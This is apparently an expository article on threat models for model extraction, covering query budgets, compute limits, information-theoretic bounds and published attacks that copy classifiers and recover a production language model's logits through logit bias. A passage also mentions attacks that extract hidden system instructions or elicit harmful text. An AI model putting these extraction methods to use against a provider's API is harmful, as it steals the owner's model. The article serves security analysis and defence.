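# Computing power and query budgets in threat models for model extraction

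## Model extraction and the resources an attacker spends

Model extraction, or model stealing, is an attack in which someone who can only send inputs to a machine-learning model and read its outputs builds a copy of it. Companies often keep a model on their own servers and sell access through an API, a programming interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Each output reveals some information about the model. Whether an attacker can rebuild the model from this information depends on how many queries they can make, how much each output reveals, what they knew beforehand and how much computing they can do. A claim that a model is safe from extraction therefore applies only to attackers with particular limits.

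The model under attack is the victim model, each input sent to it is a query, and the copy is the extracted model. In the simplest attack, the attacker collects a set of inputs, records the victim model's answer to each, and trains a new model on the pairs. An adaptive attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, for instance by asking about the inputs on which the current copy is least certain. The attacker never sees the victim model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Copying the model file off a server is direct theft, which *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) explicitly distinguishes from extraction. Query limits do not prevent such theft.

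### What an answer contains

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five kinds of output from a classifier. The table shows each for one photograph and four possible classes. It also includes the embedding, which comes from a different kind of model.

| Kind of answer | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|
| Hard label | cat |
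| Label and score | cat 0.60 |
| Top-k scores (k = 2) | cat 0.60, fox 0.20 |
| All scores | cat 0.60, fox 0.20, dog 0.15, hare 0.05 |
| Logits | cat 4.49, fox 3.39, dog 3.10, hare 2.00 |
| Embedding | a vector of, say, 512 numbers and no label |

Logits are the raw scores a model computes before converting them into probabilities. The conversion exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits therefore reveal slightly more than the full set of probabilities. An attacker with hard-label access sees only the predicted label, such as "cat" for a photograph, and learns much less from each query, because most small changes to the photograph don't change the label, while nearly all of them change the probabilities slightly.

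An encoder returns an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the input. The attacker in *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) collects these embeddings and trains another encoder on them. Some services explain a decision by returning a counterfactual, a nearby input that would have received a different label. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) shows that a few well-chosen queries to such a service can recover a linear model's exact parameters.

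Besides the text of an answer, some language model interfaces return log-probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word), and some show the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports that many providers have restricted log-probabilities because of the extraction risk, and that OpenAI shows only summaries of the reasoning of its o-series models. Providers can therefore change how much information each answer contains from one release to the next.

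### What counts as a copy

An attacker cannot learn the exact weights of the usual kinds of neural network through any number of queries, because many different sets of weights give identical answers. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, 3x + 1) and whose output the next layer multiplies by 2 contributes the same amount for every x as a neuron that computes max(0, 6x + 2) with a multiplier of 1. The same is true if the neuron's weight and bias are multiplied by any other positive factor and the next layer's multiplier is divided by it. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the network's output unchanged, and a layer of 100 neurons has about 10<sup>158</sup> orderings. An attack can therefore recover the weights only up to such changes.

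Jagielski and colleagues therefore define three goals that answers alone can settle. Write $O$ for the victim model and $\hat{O}$ for the extracted model.

Functional equivalence is the most demanding. It requires the two models to agree on every possible input:

$$\hat{O}(x) = O(x) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

Fidelity is agreement on inputs drawn from a stated distribution $D_F$. When only the top label matters, it is

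$$\Pr_{x \sim D_F}\left[\arg\max \hat{O}(x) = \arg\max O(x)\right].$$

Task accuracy compares the extracted model with the truth and leaves the victim model out of the formula. For inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$, drawn from the task's distribution $D_A$, it is

$$\Pr_{(x,y) \sim D_A}\left[\arg\max \hat{O}(x) = y\right].$$

Fidelity and task accuracy measure different things whenever the victim model makes mistakes. If the victim is right on 90% of inputs and the copy on 95%, they must disagree on at least 5%. A fidelity figure also means little without the distribution of inputs it was measured on. Jagielski and colleagues retrained a small classifier of clothing images on the victim model's answers, and the copies agreed with it on 93.4% of ordinary test images but only 60.2% of uniformly random inputs.

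An attacker's motive determines which goal matters. Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'*, separate theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants to stop paying for the API or to sell a rival service, and will accept a copy that corrects the victim model's errors. An attacker doing reconnaissance is preparing another attack, such as finding an email that a spam filter will let through, and wants the copy to keep those errors. A defence said to "prevent extraction" may therefore stop only one of these attackers.

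### Distillation

Attackers usually turn answers into a copy by distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it in 2015 as a way to compress large models. The student can learn more from the teacher's scores than from a label, such as that the cat in the photograph above looks more like a fox than a hare. The trainer can make the lower scores more prominent with a temperature T above 1, raising each score to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At T = 2, the scores 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05 become roughly 0.42, 0.24, 0.21 and 0.12.

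To extract a language model, an attacker usually sends it prompts, stores the text responses and trains a student model to give similar responses to the same prompts. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines extraction as picking the student that minimises the total discrepancy from the recorded answers. A company uses the same procedure to distil its own model, but it is extraction when the teacher model belongs to someone who has not agreed to it.

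### The four resources

Each query costs money and raises the risk that the provider notices the attack. The query budget q is the maximum number of queries the attacker can make across all accounts. Libon and colleagues distinguish it from a data budget, the number of distinct prompts the attacker has, because the cost of getting good new prompts grows very differently from the cost of making more calls. An attacker with more queries than prompts can send the same prompt several times.

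More queries do not always give a better copy. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) varied the budget of four attacks on language models from 100 to 10,000 queries. As the budget grew, the copy's capability held steady under one attack, rose slightly under another and fell under the other two, most sharply under Model Leeching between 1,000 and 10,000 queries. A large budget is still a concern, because it is only an upper limit, and an attacker who gets a better copy with 1,000 queries can stop there.

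The second resource is the information in each answer, and the attacker can often make up for less informative answers with more queries. The third is prior knowledge, which includes data from the victim model's field, a good guess at its architecture, and public models to start the copy from. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the victim model had been trained on a billion private Instagram images. The attacker had 1.3 million public photographs, ignored their existing labels, and needed the victim model only to supply new ones.

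An attacker uses computing power, the fourth resource, to choose queries, train the copy and solve for weights, and with enough of it might train a model from scratch instead. Researchers differ on whether to count it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists computing resources and time as limits on the attacker, along with the query budget. Libon and colleagues count only queries and prompts. They exclude everything the attacker does locally, because the provider controls access to the API, while the attacker's own resources determine how much local work is possible.

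### Bounded and unbounded adversaries

In cryptography, *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000) specifies an adversary by its running time and its number of queries, and considers the greatest advantage that any adversary within those limits can gain. Earlier work had tracked only running time, since an attacker cannot make more queries than it has steps. The paper separates the two because genuine answers from the system under attack are usually harder to get than local computation. Its definition of running time also includes the time the system takes to answer. For extraction, that would count the provider's computation as the attacker's, so it makes more sense to let the compute budget t cover only the attacker's own steps.

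An adversary is bounded if its computation t is limited, and unbounded otherwise. An unbounded adversary may still make only a small number of queries q. Discussions of extraction can easily confuse an attacker with no limit on t, one with a very large t, and one with no limit on q.

Even with no limit on computation t, an attacker can learn only what the answers to their queries determine. Suppose the victim model computes ax + b for secret numbers a and b, and the attacker has a single query. If they query x = 2 and receive 7, every pair with 2a + b = 7 fits, and no amount of computation can identify the right one. A second query at a different x would let them find a and b with simple arithmetic.

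Even a very large t is a limit, so a government with the largest data centre on Earth is still a bounded adversary. The size of t can matter a great deal. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, 2<sup>60</sup> processor cycles take nine years on one 4-gigahertz processor and under a minute on the fastest supercomputer. But 2<sup>120</sup> steps, a figure from George Mason University course notes, would take a machine that performs 2<sup>60</sup> operations a second about 37 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

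If q is unlimited and the set of possible inputs is finite, the attacker can query every input and record the answers in a table. This table is functionally equivalent to the victim model, and building it involves no learning. For 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images with 256 shades, the table would have about 10<sup>1888</sup> rows, so the attacker would also need an astronomical t. An unlimited query budget means something weaker in applied papers. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* grants the attacker an "unrestricted query budget", meaning that the attacker holds datasets from the victim model's domains and can query with them without a cap.

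In theoretical work, the limit on t is usually a polynomial in the size n of the problem, such as n<sup>3</sup>. An exponential number of steps, such as 2<sup>n</sup>, exceeds that limit. At n = 100, n<sup>3</sup> is a million steps, which a 4-gigahertz processor taking one step per cycle finishes in a quarter of a millisecond. The same processor would need about ten trillion years for 2<sup>100</sup> steps. Doubling n multiplies n<sup>3</sup> by eight but squares 2<sup>n</sup>. For anyone who must protect a particular model, the convention's weakness is that it describes how the number of steps grows but not how many steps an attack takes at a given size.

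Security is information-theoretic if it holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, because the attacker's observations do not contain enough information to succeed. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that the one-time pad, a cipher with a random key as long as the message, has this property. Computational security holds only against attackers with limited computing power. John Nash described this idea in letters declassified in 2012, which LibreTexts' *Basing Cryptography on Limits of Computation* quotes. He observed that a short stretch of enciphered text practically determines the key, but that the cipher could still be secure in practice if finding the key took long enough. Likewise, model extraction can fail because the victim's answers are consistent with many different models, or because they determine one model that nobody can compute in reasonable time.

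### A template for security claims

These pieces fit into one sentence, which any claim of security against extraction should be able to complete:

> A victim model is drawn at random from a stated class and answers queries through a stated interface. Any attacker with prior knowledge K who makes at most q queries and uses at most t computing steps has a probability of at most δ of reaching goal G.

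The random draw is needed because, for any fixed model, some program prints a copy of it without making any queries. The claim is therefore meaningful only if the attacker starts out uncertain which model it faces.

The hardest part of the template to satisfy is "no attacker", because it covers every strategy. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) models extraction as a game in which the attacker has a fixed number of queries and wins if the copy's gain on the task passes a threshold. The paper describes this attacker as "budget-constrained but otherwise computationally unbounded", but the rules also require the attacker to always query the candidate on which the current copy is most uncertain. The main theorem, a lower bound on how many queries the defence causes the attacker to waste, depends on this rule. An unbounded adversary in the cryptographic sense could choose queries differently,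 and the theorem would not apply to it.

The attacks that made extraction a research field show the template at work. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied services from Amazon, BigML and others that let customers train small models and query them for a fee. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which gives an input x with d features the probability

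$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}.$$

The secret consists of the d numbers in w and the number β. Given the probability, the attacker can invert the logistic function to obtain $w \cdot x + \beta = \ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}$, a linear equation in the unknowns. With d + 1 independent queries, the attacker has as many equations as unknowns. Solving them yields the exact parameters, because the model has no hidden neurons to rescale or reorder.

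For models with more classes, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, the equations are no longer linear, and Tramèr and colleagues solved them by numerical minimisation. They also tried to extract the same types of model from hard labels alone, by training a copy on those labels.

| Victim model | Answers | Queries | Agreement on tested inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | Scores | 41 on average, 113 at most | 100% |
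| Logistic regression, two classes | Hard label | 827 on average | over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | All scores | 260 on average, 650 at most | 100% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | Hard label | 26,000 on average, 65,000 at most | over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | All scores | 5,410 on average, 11,125 at most | over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | Hard label | 108,200 on average | 98% to 99% |

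In the template for two-class logistic regression, the interface returns scores, K is the model type and the list of features, and G is agreement on every tested input. With q = d + 1, the claim of security is false even for a tiny t. Tramèr and colleagues ran their computations on a two-core laptop without a graphics processor, and solved a related model with 530 unknowns in about three seconds. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's live service. One extraction there took 650 queries and 70 seconds, most of it spent waiting for replies, and cost seven cents. With q = d, there is one more unknown than there are equations, so the attacker cannot determine the exact parameters even with unlimited computing power.

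Withholding the confidence scores raised the number of queries as much as a hundredfold, but the attack remained feasible. Rounding the scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on the multi-class attack. Rounding to two weakened it, but it still worked far better than the version that used only class labels. Computing took up more of the attack when the victim model was a neural network or was large. The neural networks' equations had at most 2,225 unknowns, yet solving them took minutes instead of seconds, and the minimisation could produce a model that did not quite match the victim. Tramèr and colleagues also extracted a face-recognition model, a logistic regression with 40 classes and 412,160 unknowns. Solving its equations took 10 hours, and they estimated that the 41,216 queries would take less than one hour.

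## Query limits that hold whatever the attacker's computing power

An attacker with unlimited computing power can check every possible set of weights against the recorded answers, but cannot tell which of the sets that fit belongs to the victim model. A query limit can therefore protect a model even from this attacker, provided that enough sets of weights fit the answers.

### Counting the unknown bits

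Let H be the set of functions that the victim model might compute, given everything the attacker knows beforehand, and let |H| be their number. Assume that all of them are equally likely and that an answer can take A different values. After q queries, the attacker has seen one of at most A<sup>q</sup> sequences of answers. An attacker who follows a fixed rule produces one copy for each sequence, so at most A<sup>q</sup> different copies in all, and each copy is functionally equivalent to at most one member of H. Hence

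$$\Pr[\text{exact copy}] \le \frac{A^q}{|H|}.$$

The rule may choose each query in light of earlier answers, so the bound covers adaptive attackers. It also covers attackers who toss coins, because a random strategy is an average of fixed ones. The compute budget t appears nowhere in the argument. To be certain of an exact copy, the attacker needs

$$q \ge \frac{\log_2 |H|}{\log_2 A},$$

which is the number of unknown bits divided by the most bits that one answer can carry.

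If an attacker knows only the architecture of a victim model with one million 16-bit parameters, 16 million bits are unknown, assuming every setting of the weights gives a different function. Some settings give the same function, because reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the output, but the orderings of a 100-neuron layer account for only about 525 bits.

| What each answer contains | Bits per answer, at most | Queries needed for an exact copy, at least |
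|---|---|---|
| Hard label, 2 classes | 1 | 16 million |
| Hard label, 10 classes | 3.32 | 4.8 million |
| Hard label, 1,000 classes | 9.97 | 1.6 million |
| 10 logits of 32 bits | 320 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 logits of 32 bits | 32,000 | 500 |

The threshold is so sharp that, with 10-class labels, an attacker who stops ten queries short of it has at most one chance in ten billion of copying the model exactly. But the threshold varies by a factor of thousands depending on the interface, and one of only 500 queries gives almost no protection, since an ordinary customer might make that many in an afternoon.

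For language models the same sum depends on which probabilities the provider returns with the text. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, list OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude as returning none, Azure's OpenAI service as returning the top 5, and GPT-4 and Gemini as returning the top 20. Consider a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters that writes replies of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. A reply without probabilities carries at most 16,600 bits, so an exact copy takes at least 960 million queries. Adding the top 20 tokens and their 32-bit probabilities at each position brings the minimum down to about 16 million. Both figures are generous to the attacker, because real text is predictable and carries far fewer bits than the maximum. (Liu and colleagues also define a security level by the number of queries an attack needs, but the attack they mean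 extracts training text and does not copy the model.)

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows how close a real attack can get to the minimum number of queries when an interface returns only the most likely next token but lets the customer first add a bonus to the logits of chosen tokens. By varying the bonuses, an attacker can recover the logits that the model computed for a given prompt. If the attacker changes one token's bonus at a time, each query gives a yes-or-no answer, and binary search takes about 13 queries per logit for six bits of precision. If the attacker changes 300 bonuses at once, the answer can be any of about 300 tokens and carries up to 8.2 bits. The counting bound is then about 1.5 queries per logit for six bits of precision, or 3.6 for 23 bits, and the paper's best attack needs only about one more query per logit. The calculation assumes that logits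 are spread evenly over a range of 100, which the paper calls unrealistic. A better guess at their distribution would leave fewer unknown bits and lower the minimum.

### How many random examples are enough

The counting bound gives a number of queries below which exact copying fails. A classic result in learning theory gives a number above which an unbounded attacker gets a good copy, even if they choose no queries at all and simply receive the victim's labels on m inputs drawn at random. The attacker searches H for any function that fits all m labels and outputs it. In lecture notes from Princeton, Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, prove that if

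$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ the copy disagrees with the victim model on at most a share ε of inputs from the same distribution. (Here δ is the attacker's chance of failure. In the template for security claims it was their chance of success.)

The proof starts with a candidate that disagrees with the victim on more than a share ε of inputs. It matches the victim's label on one random input with probability below 1 − ε, and on all m with probability below (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−εm</sup>. H contains at most |H| such candidates, so the chance that any of them matches all m labels is below |H|e<sup>−εm</sup>. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

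For the model with 16 million unknown bits, ln|H| is 11.1 million, so at ε = 0.01 the attacker needs about 1.1 billion labelled examples. Reducing the chance of failure to one in a million adds only about 1,400 examples. The number of examples depends mostly on ln|H| and ε.

The 4.8 million figure is for an exact copy and the 1.1 billion figure is for 99% fidelity, and only the second assumes random inputs, so they are not two ends of one range. Learning from random inputs can itself require many queries. *Improved Bounds on Quantum Learning Algorithms* (Atici and Servedio, 2004) cites a lower bound of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε for learning from random examples under the least favourable distribution. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the functions in H can label in every possible way.

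*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) uses a very small model to show how choosing the inputs can reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. The model takes one number and outputs yes if the number is above a secret threshold. An attacker who queries random inputs must roughly double the number of queries to halve the error, but one who chooses the inputs can run a binary search, which halves the error with each query. If the threshold lies between 0 and 1, six queries locate it to within 0.01.

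### Why useful copies need far fewer queries

Prior knowledge reduces the numerator of the counting bound. Suppose the victim model is a public model whose owner retrained only the last 10,000 parameters, and the attacker recognises the public model. The number of unknown bits falls from 16 million to 160,000, although the model file is the same size. The minimum for an exact copy from 10-class labels drops from 4.8 million queries to 48,000, and the number of random examples that suffice for 99% fidelity drops from 1.1 billion to 11 million. The bound is therefore hard for a provider to use, because it depends on what attackers know, which the provider can only guess.

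Approximate copying is also an easier goal. If two candidates disagree on more than a share 2ε of inputs, no copy can be within ε of both, so an attacker must still tell such candidates apart. Candidates closer together than that may not need separating. Let M be the largest number of functions in H of which every two disagree on more than a share 2ε. The counting argument then applies with M in place of |H|, and an attacker who gets yes-or-no answers and wants to succeed with probability 1 − δ whatever the victim model needs at least

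$$q \ge \log_2\big((1-\delta)M\big).$$

*A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) credits a bound of this form to Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1993), who proved it for any questions with two possible answers. In the threshold example with ε = 0.01, M is 50 and the bound is six queries, the same number that binary search uses. For a large neural network, M is hard to calculate, but it may be far smaller than |H| because changing the last few bits of a weight usually alters very few predictions.

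Published attacks give upper limits on the number of queries needed to make a useful copy, and these limits can fall quickly. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, copied a classifier of small images in ten classes from hard labels alone, without its training data. They used 8 million queries, while an earlier attack with the same access to the victim had used 4,000 million. They trained a generator to produce the query images, starting it on public photographs of unrelated objects or on drawings of overlapping shapes, and used the current copy to keep the generator's images varied across the classes. An attacker with plenty of suitable unlabelled data can need even fewer queries, as few as 250 in one attack that a later section describes.

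### Eliminating candidates with chosen queries

Binary search on a threshold is a special case of a strategy that works for any finite H. The attacker keeps a list of all the functions consistent with the answers so far. Assuming yes-or-no answers, they query the input that divides the list most evenly between functions that output yes and those that output no. They then remove every function whose output differs from the answer received, and repeat until one is left.

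The number of queries needed depends on how evenly queries can divide the list. Let γ be the smallest share of candidates that the best query is guaranteed to eliminate, taken over all lists of two or more candidates that could arise. After q queries, at most (1 − γ)<sup>q</sup>|H| candidates remain, so (ln|H|)/γ queries are enough, a bound usually written O(log|H|/γ). Atici and Servedio present it alongside two lower bounds that hold for every learner, one of order 1/γ and one of order log|H|. Up to constant factors, the optimal number of queries therefore lies between the larger of these lower bounds and their product, and elimination uses at most the square of the optimal number.

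The value of γ varies widely between classes of functions. For thresholds with a million possible positions, γ is at least 1/3, and about 20 queries find the right threshold. Another class has the smallest γ that Atici and Servedio's lower limit allows. With N possible inputs, this class contains the function that always returns no and, for each input, a function that returns yes only on that input. Any query separates one candidate from the rest, so γ is 1/(N + 1). If the victim always returns no, the attacker must query all N inputs to be sure of it.

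The strategy requires the attacker to store the whole list and try every input against it before each query. No physical computer could do this with 2<sup>16,000,000</sup> candidates, so the upper bound applies only to an attacker with unlimited t. The lower bounds apply to every attacker, because one with limited t cannot do better than one with unlimited t.

Another lower bound comes from supposing that the attacker has help. *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (Goschin, 2012) studies a teacher who knows the target function and shows the learner the fewest labelled examples that rule out every other function in the class. The teacher and learner both have unlimited computing power. The teaching dimension is the number of examples needed for the hardest function in the class. No attacker can be sure of using fewer queries than this, because at best they guess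 the queries the teacher would have picked.

For the class just described, the teaching dimension is N because the function that always answers no requires N examples. Every other function requires only one, so the average over the class is about two. An attacker without a teacher still has to find that one example, which can take nearly N queries, so a low teaching dimension does not mean that extraction takes few queries. The gap between the worst case and the average also appears in ordinary models. For linear classifiers on n yes-or-no features, Goschin lists a teaching dimension of order 2<sup>n</sup> but an average of at most n<sup>2</sup>. At n = 30, that is on the order of a billion examples for the hardest classifier and no more than 900 on average. A security claim based on the hardest member of a class may not apply to the model that a company deploys.

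These results also depend on the attacker asking about one input at a time. *Bounds in Query Learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2019) considers a learner who can submit a whole hypothesis and receive either confirmation or an input on which it is wrong. If the model answers yes on only one input, submitting the hypothesis "always no" reveals that input in a single query. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no commercial prediction service that accepted such queries.

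### Small networks that take 2<sup>80</sup> queries to copy

Jagielski and colleagues proved that neural networks can hide a single unusual answer in the same way. Their Theorem 1 shows that when each input feature takes p possible values, such as the 256 brightness levels of a pixel, extracting some networks of depth 2 and width 3k takes on the order of p<sup>k</sup> queries, even if every answer includes the logits.

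The construction uses neurons that compute max(0, z). A weighted sum of three of them can form a triangular bump, a function of one feature that equals 1 at a chosen value and 0 at the other p − 1 values. The network has one bump for each of k features. It adds the bumps, subtracts k − 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. If all k features have their chosen values, the sum of the bumps is k and the output is 1. Otherwise the sum is at most k − 1 and the output is 0.

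There are p<sup>k</sup> such networks, one for each choice of the secret values. A query that returns 0 rules out only the network whose secret values were in the query. If the secret is chosen at random, q queries find it with probability at most q/p<sup>k</sup>. Unlimited computation doesn't improve these odds, because a 0 reveals only that the queried values are not the secret. With p = 256 and k = 10, the network has only 30 neurons in its hidden layer, but there are 2<sup>80</sup> possibilities, about 10<sup>24</sup>. An attacker making a billion queries a second would need 38 million years to try them all.

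The counting bound is far too low here. The secret is 80 bits long, so with one-bit answers the bound gives a minimum of only 80 queries. It counts each answer as a full bit of information, but the attacker can predict nearly every answer in advance, so the first one carries only about 7 × 10<sup>−23</sup> bits on average.

The attacker does not need to find the secret to reach high fidelity. A copy that always returns 0 takes no queries to make and agrees with the victim on all but one in 2<sup>80</sup> combinations of the ten features, so its fidelity on uniformly random inputs is almost perfect. The template's security claim is therefore true for functional equivalence but false for 99% fidelity. Requiring only fidelity also limits how hard such searches can be in general. If each hidden region covers a share of inputs just above ε, there can be at most about 1/ε separate regions to check,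 which is 100 at ε = 0.01. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) credits Dasgupta with a lower bound of this type, proportional to the smaller of 1/ε and a measure of how many such exceptions the class can hide.

The objection is decisive for a thief, who wants a copy that works on ordinary inputs, but weaker for an attacker doing reconnaissance. If the rare input is a trigger planted to make a spam filter let a message through, it may be the only thing the attacker wants to know, and a copy can match the filter on ordinary email without revealing it. Still, the theorem concerns networks built to be difficult, and is no reason to think that a network trained on real data is one of them. Jagielski and colleagues conclude only that any efficient attack said to achieve functional equivalence must rely on assumptions that exclude such cases.

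### Decision trees and forests

Query bounds exist for some models that companies use. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) studies decision trees, which classify an input by comparing its features with thresholds, and random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. The attacker has a generous interface. For any input and any region of the input space, the service returns a label and the nearest counterfactual in that region.

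The attack starts with the whole space and queries its centre. The service returns a point just across a boundary, which reveals a threshold. The attacker cuts the space in two there and repeats this in each part. When the service finds no point with a different label in a part, the whole part must have one label and needs no more queries. At the end, the attacker has a copy that is provably functionally equivalent to the victim model.

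The model's thresholds divide the input space into cells. In the worst case, neighboring cells always have different labels, as on a chessboard, and the attacker has to query every cell. If n thresholds are spread evenly over r features, the number of queries grows like (n/r)<sup>r</sup> for fixed r. In Khouna and colleagues' analysis, the worst-case number of queries is twice the number of cells, minus one. Twenty thresholds on two features make 121 cells and take 241 queries, while the same twenty spread over ten features make 59,049 cells and take 118,097 queries.

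Khouna and colleagues compare the attack's query count with that of an attacker who already has the model and only needs to confirm it, which takes 2n + 1 queries. That is 41 in both examples, so the real attacker uses about 6 times as many in the first and 2,900 times as many in the second. They also prove that no other attack that repeatedly divides the space can guarantee a better ratio, though a completely different kind of attack might.

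Trained models were much easier to extract than chessboards. On several public datasets, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the method of Tramèr and colleagues, which requires the service to reveal which leaf of the tree an input reaches. For random forests trained on a criminal-justice dataset, the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of nodes, because large forests contain a lot of redundancy.

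The number of queries also depends on the type of explanation the service returns. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that extracting a linear classifier takes additional label queries if the service returns robust counterfactuals, whose new label stays the same under small changes to the input. For many other classes of model, according to *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, researchers don't yet know how many queries complete extraction requires.

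### Extraction when some answers are wrong

Chandrasekaran and colleagues include the query budget in their definition of an attack. An attacker who knows the class H sends at most q queries to a server that holds some function from H, then outputs a copy. The attacker succeeds if the copy's error, by a measure fixed in advance, is at most ε. The attack is an ε-extraction attack of complexity q if it succeeds with a stated probability for every function in H. The definition places no limit on t.

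Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. Under the definition, any active learning algorithm that may invent its own inputs is also an extraction attack with the same number of queries, so decades of upper bounds from active learning apply to extraction. The definition is less useful to defenders because it requires an attack to succeed for every function in H. If no attack does, each attacker fails on at least one function in H, but that function might be as unusual as the networks with a hidden secret. The template for security claims requires every attacker to fail on a victim model drawn at random, which is much harder to establish.

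Can a server protect itself by sometimes lying? Suppose it gives the wrong label with probability at most ρ, independently each time, in a task with two classes. As long as ρ is below one half, the attacker can send each query many times and take the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that an attack that needs q queries without noise, and fails with probability at most δ, becomes an attack that needs

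$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\; q\, \ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries and fails with probability at most 2δ. A server that lies half the time would escape this result, but its answers would be useless to customers too.

They tested this on a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 64 features, using hard labels and Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query. Without noise, the attack recovered the classifier's direction to within 10<sup>−4</sup> with 900 queries, which cost nine cents. Specifying a direction in 64 dimensions to that precision takes nearly 800 bits, so no attacker could have succeeded with many fewer yes-or-no answers. When the server flipped 40% of labels, the formula with δ = 0.01 allows for two million queries, but an algorithm designed for noisy answers needed only 36,546, or $3.65.

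The increase is about what one would expect from the amount of information in each answer. A yes-or-no answer that is wrong 40% of the time carries at most 0.029 bits, which raises the counting minimum 34-fold, to roughly 27,000 queries. Random noise thus multiplies the number of queries needed for extraction by a predictable factor but does not prevent it. On an ordinary desktop processor, the attacker's computations took under 2 minutes without noise and at most 20 minutes with it, so t did not limit the attack in either case.

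The majority vote relies on fresh noise at each query. It fails if the server always gives the same wrong answer to the same input, and it can fail if the answers to some inputs are wrong more than half the time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defence that draws a slightly different linear classifier for each query, so that mistakes cluster near the boundary between the classes. The defence defeated the active learning algorithms they tried, but a simpler algorithm that learned from random inputs still worked. The section on defences discusses whether a provider can do better by changing its outputs deliberately.

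### Measuring the bits that leak

The counting bound uses the most information that an answer could carry. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, replace this with the information it does carry about the attacker's target. They use mutual information, written I, which is the average number of bits by which an answer reduces the attacker's uncertainty. Their main theorem gives the minimum number of queries for an error probability of ε as

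$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}.$$

This cannot be right for every target. If the secret is a single bit and the first answer reveals it without noise, then I = 1 and one query is enough for an error of zero, yet the formula demands ten queries at ε = 0.001. Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a version from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, for a secret that is equally likely to be any of K possibilities:

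$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}.$$

This version is valid if I is the most information that any one answer can add to what the attacker already knows. With K = 2<sup>16,000,000</sup>, I = 3.32 and ε = 0.01, it gives 4.77 million queries, consistent with the counting bound. Its advantage is that I can be much smaller than the answer's length, as with noisy labels or a network that almost always returns 0.

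The experiments covered seven language models and three kinds of attack: getting a model to reveal the developer's hidden instructions, getting it to produce harmful text, and recovering articles that its developers had tried to make it forget. None of these attacks copies a model or recovers its weights. They took about a thousand queries to succeed when the attacker saw only the text of the answer, about a hundred when the attacker also saw logits, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the model's full reasoning.

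For attacks that adapted to earlier answers, the number of queries was close to inversely proportional to the estimated leak. On logarithmic scales, the slope was between −0.97 and −1.03 for all seven models (exact inverse proportion gives −1). Attacks that paraphrased a fixed set of prompts had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26, so they gained little from the extra information. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the leak by training a neural network to find a lower limit on I. If the true leak is larger, the true minimum number of queries is smaller than the one they plot.

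The results are good evidence that attacks on language models need fewer queries when the answers are richer, but only if the attacker adapts. They provide no figure for extraction. Learning whether a model will produce one harmful reply takes a single bit of information, while learning its weights may take trillions.

### What a query cap guarantees

Suppose the provider of the million-parameter model returns only 10-class labels and limits every attacker to one million queries. The answers then carry at most 3.3 million of the 16 million unknown bits, so the chance of an exact copy is below 10<sup>−3,800,000</sup>. This bound does not assume that any calculation is difficult, so neither faster computers nor mathematical discoveries can weaken it.

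The guarantee depends on conditions that the provider may not control. The limit of one million queries must cover every query the attacker makes, but an attacker can get around a per-account cap by pooling queries from many accounts. The 16 million bits must be unknown to the attacker, and they are not if the attacker recognises the public model that the target was built on. If the provider starts returning 1,000 logits with each answer, the same cap allows two thousand times the minimum number of queries needed to reveal those bits.

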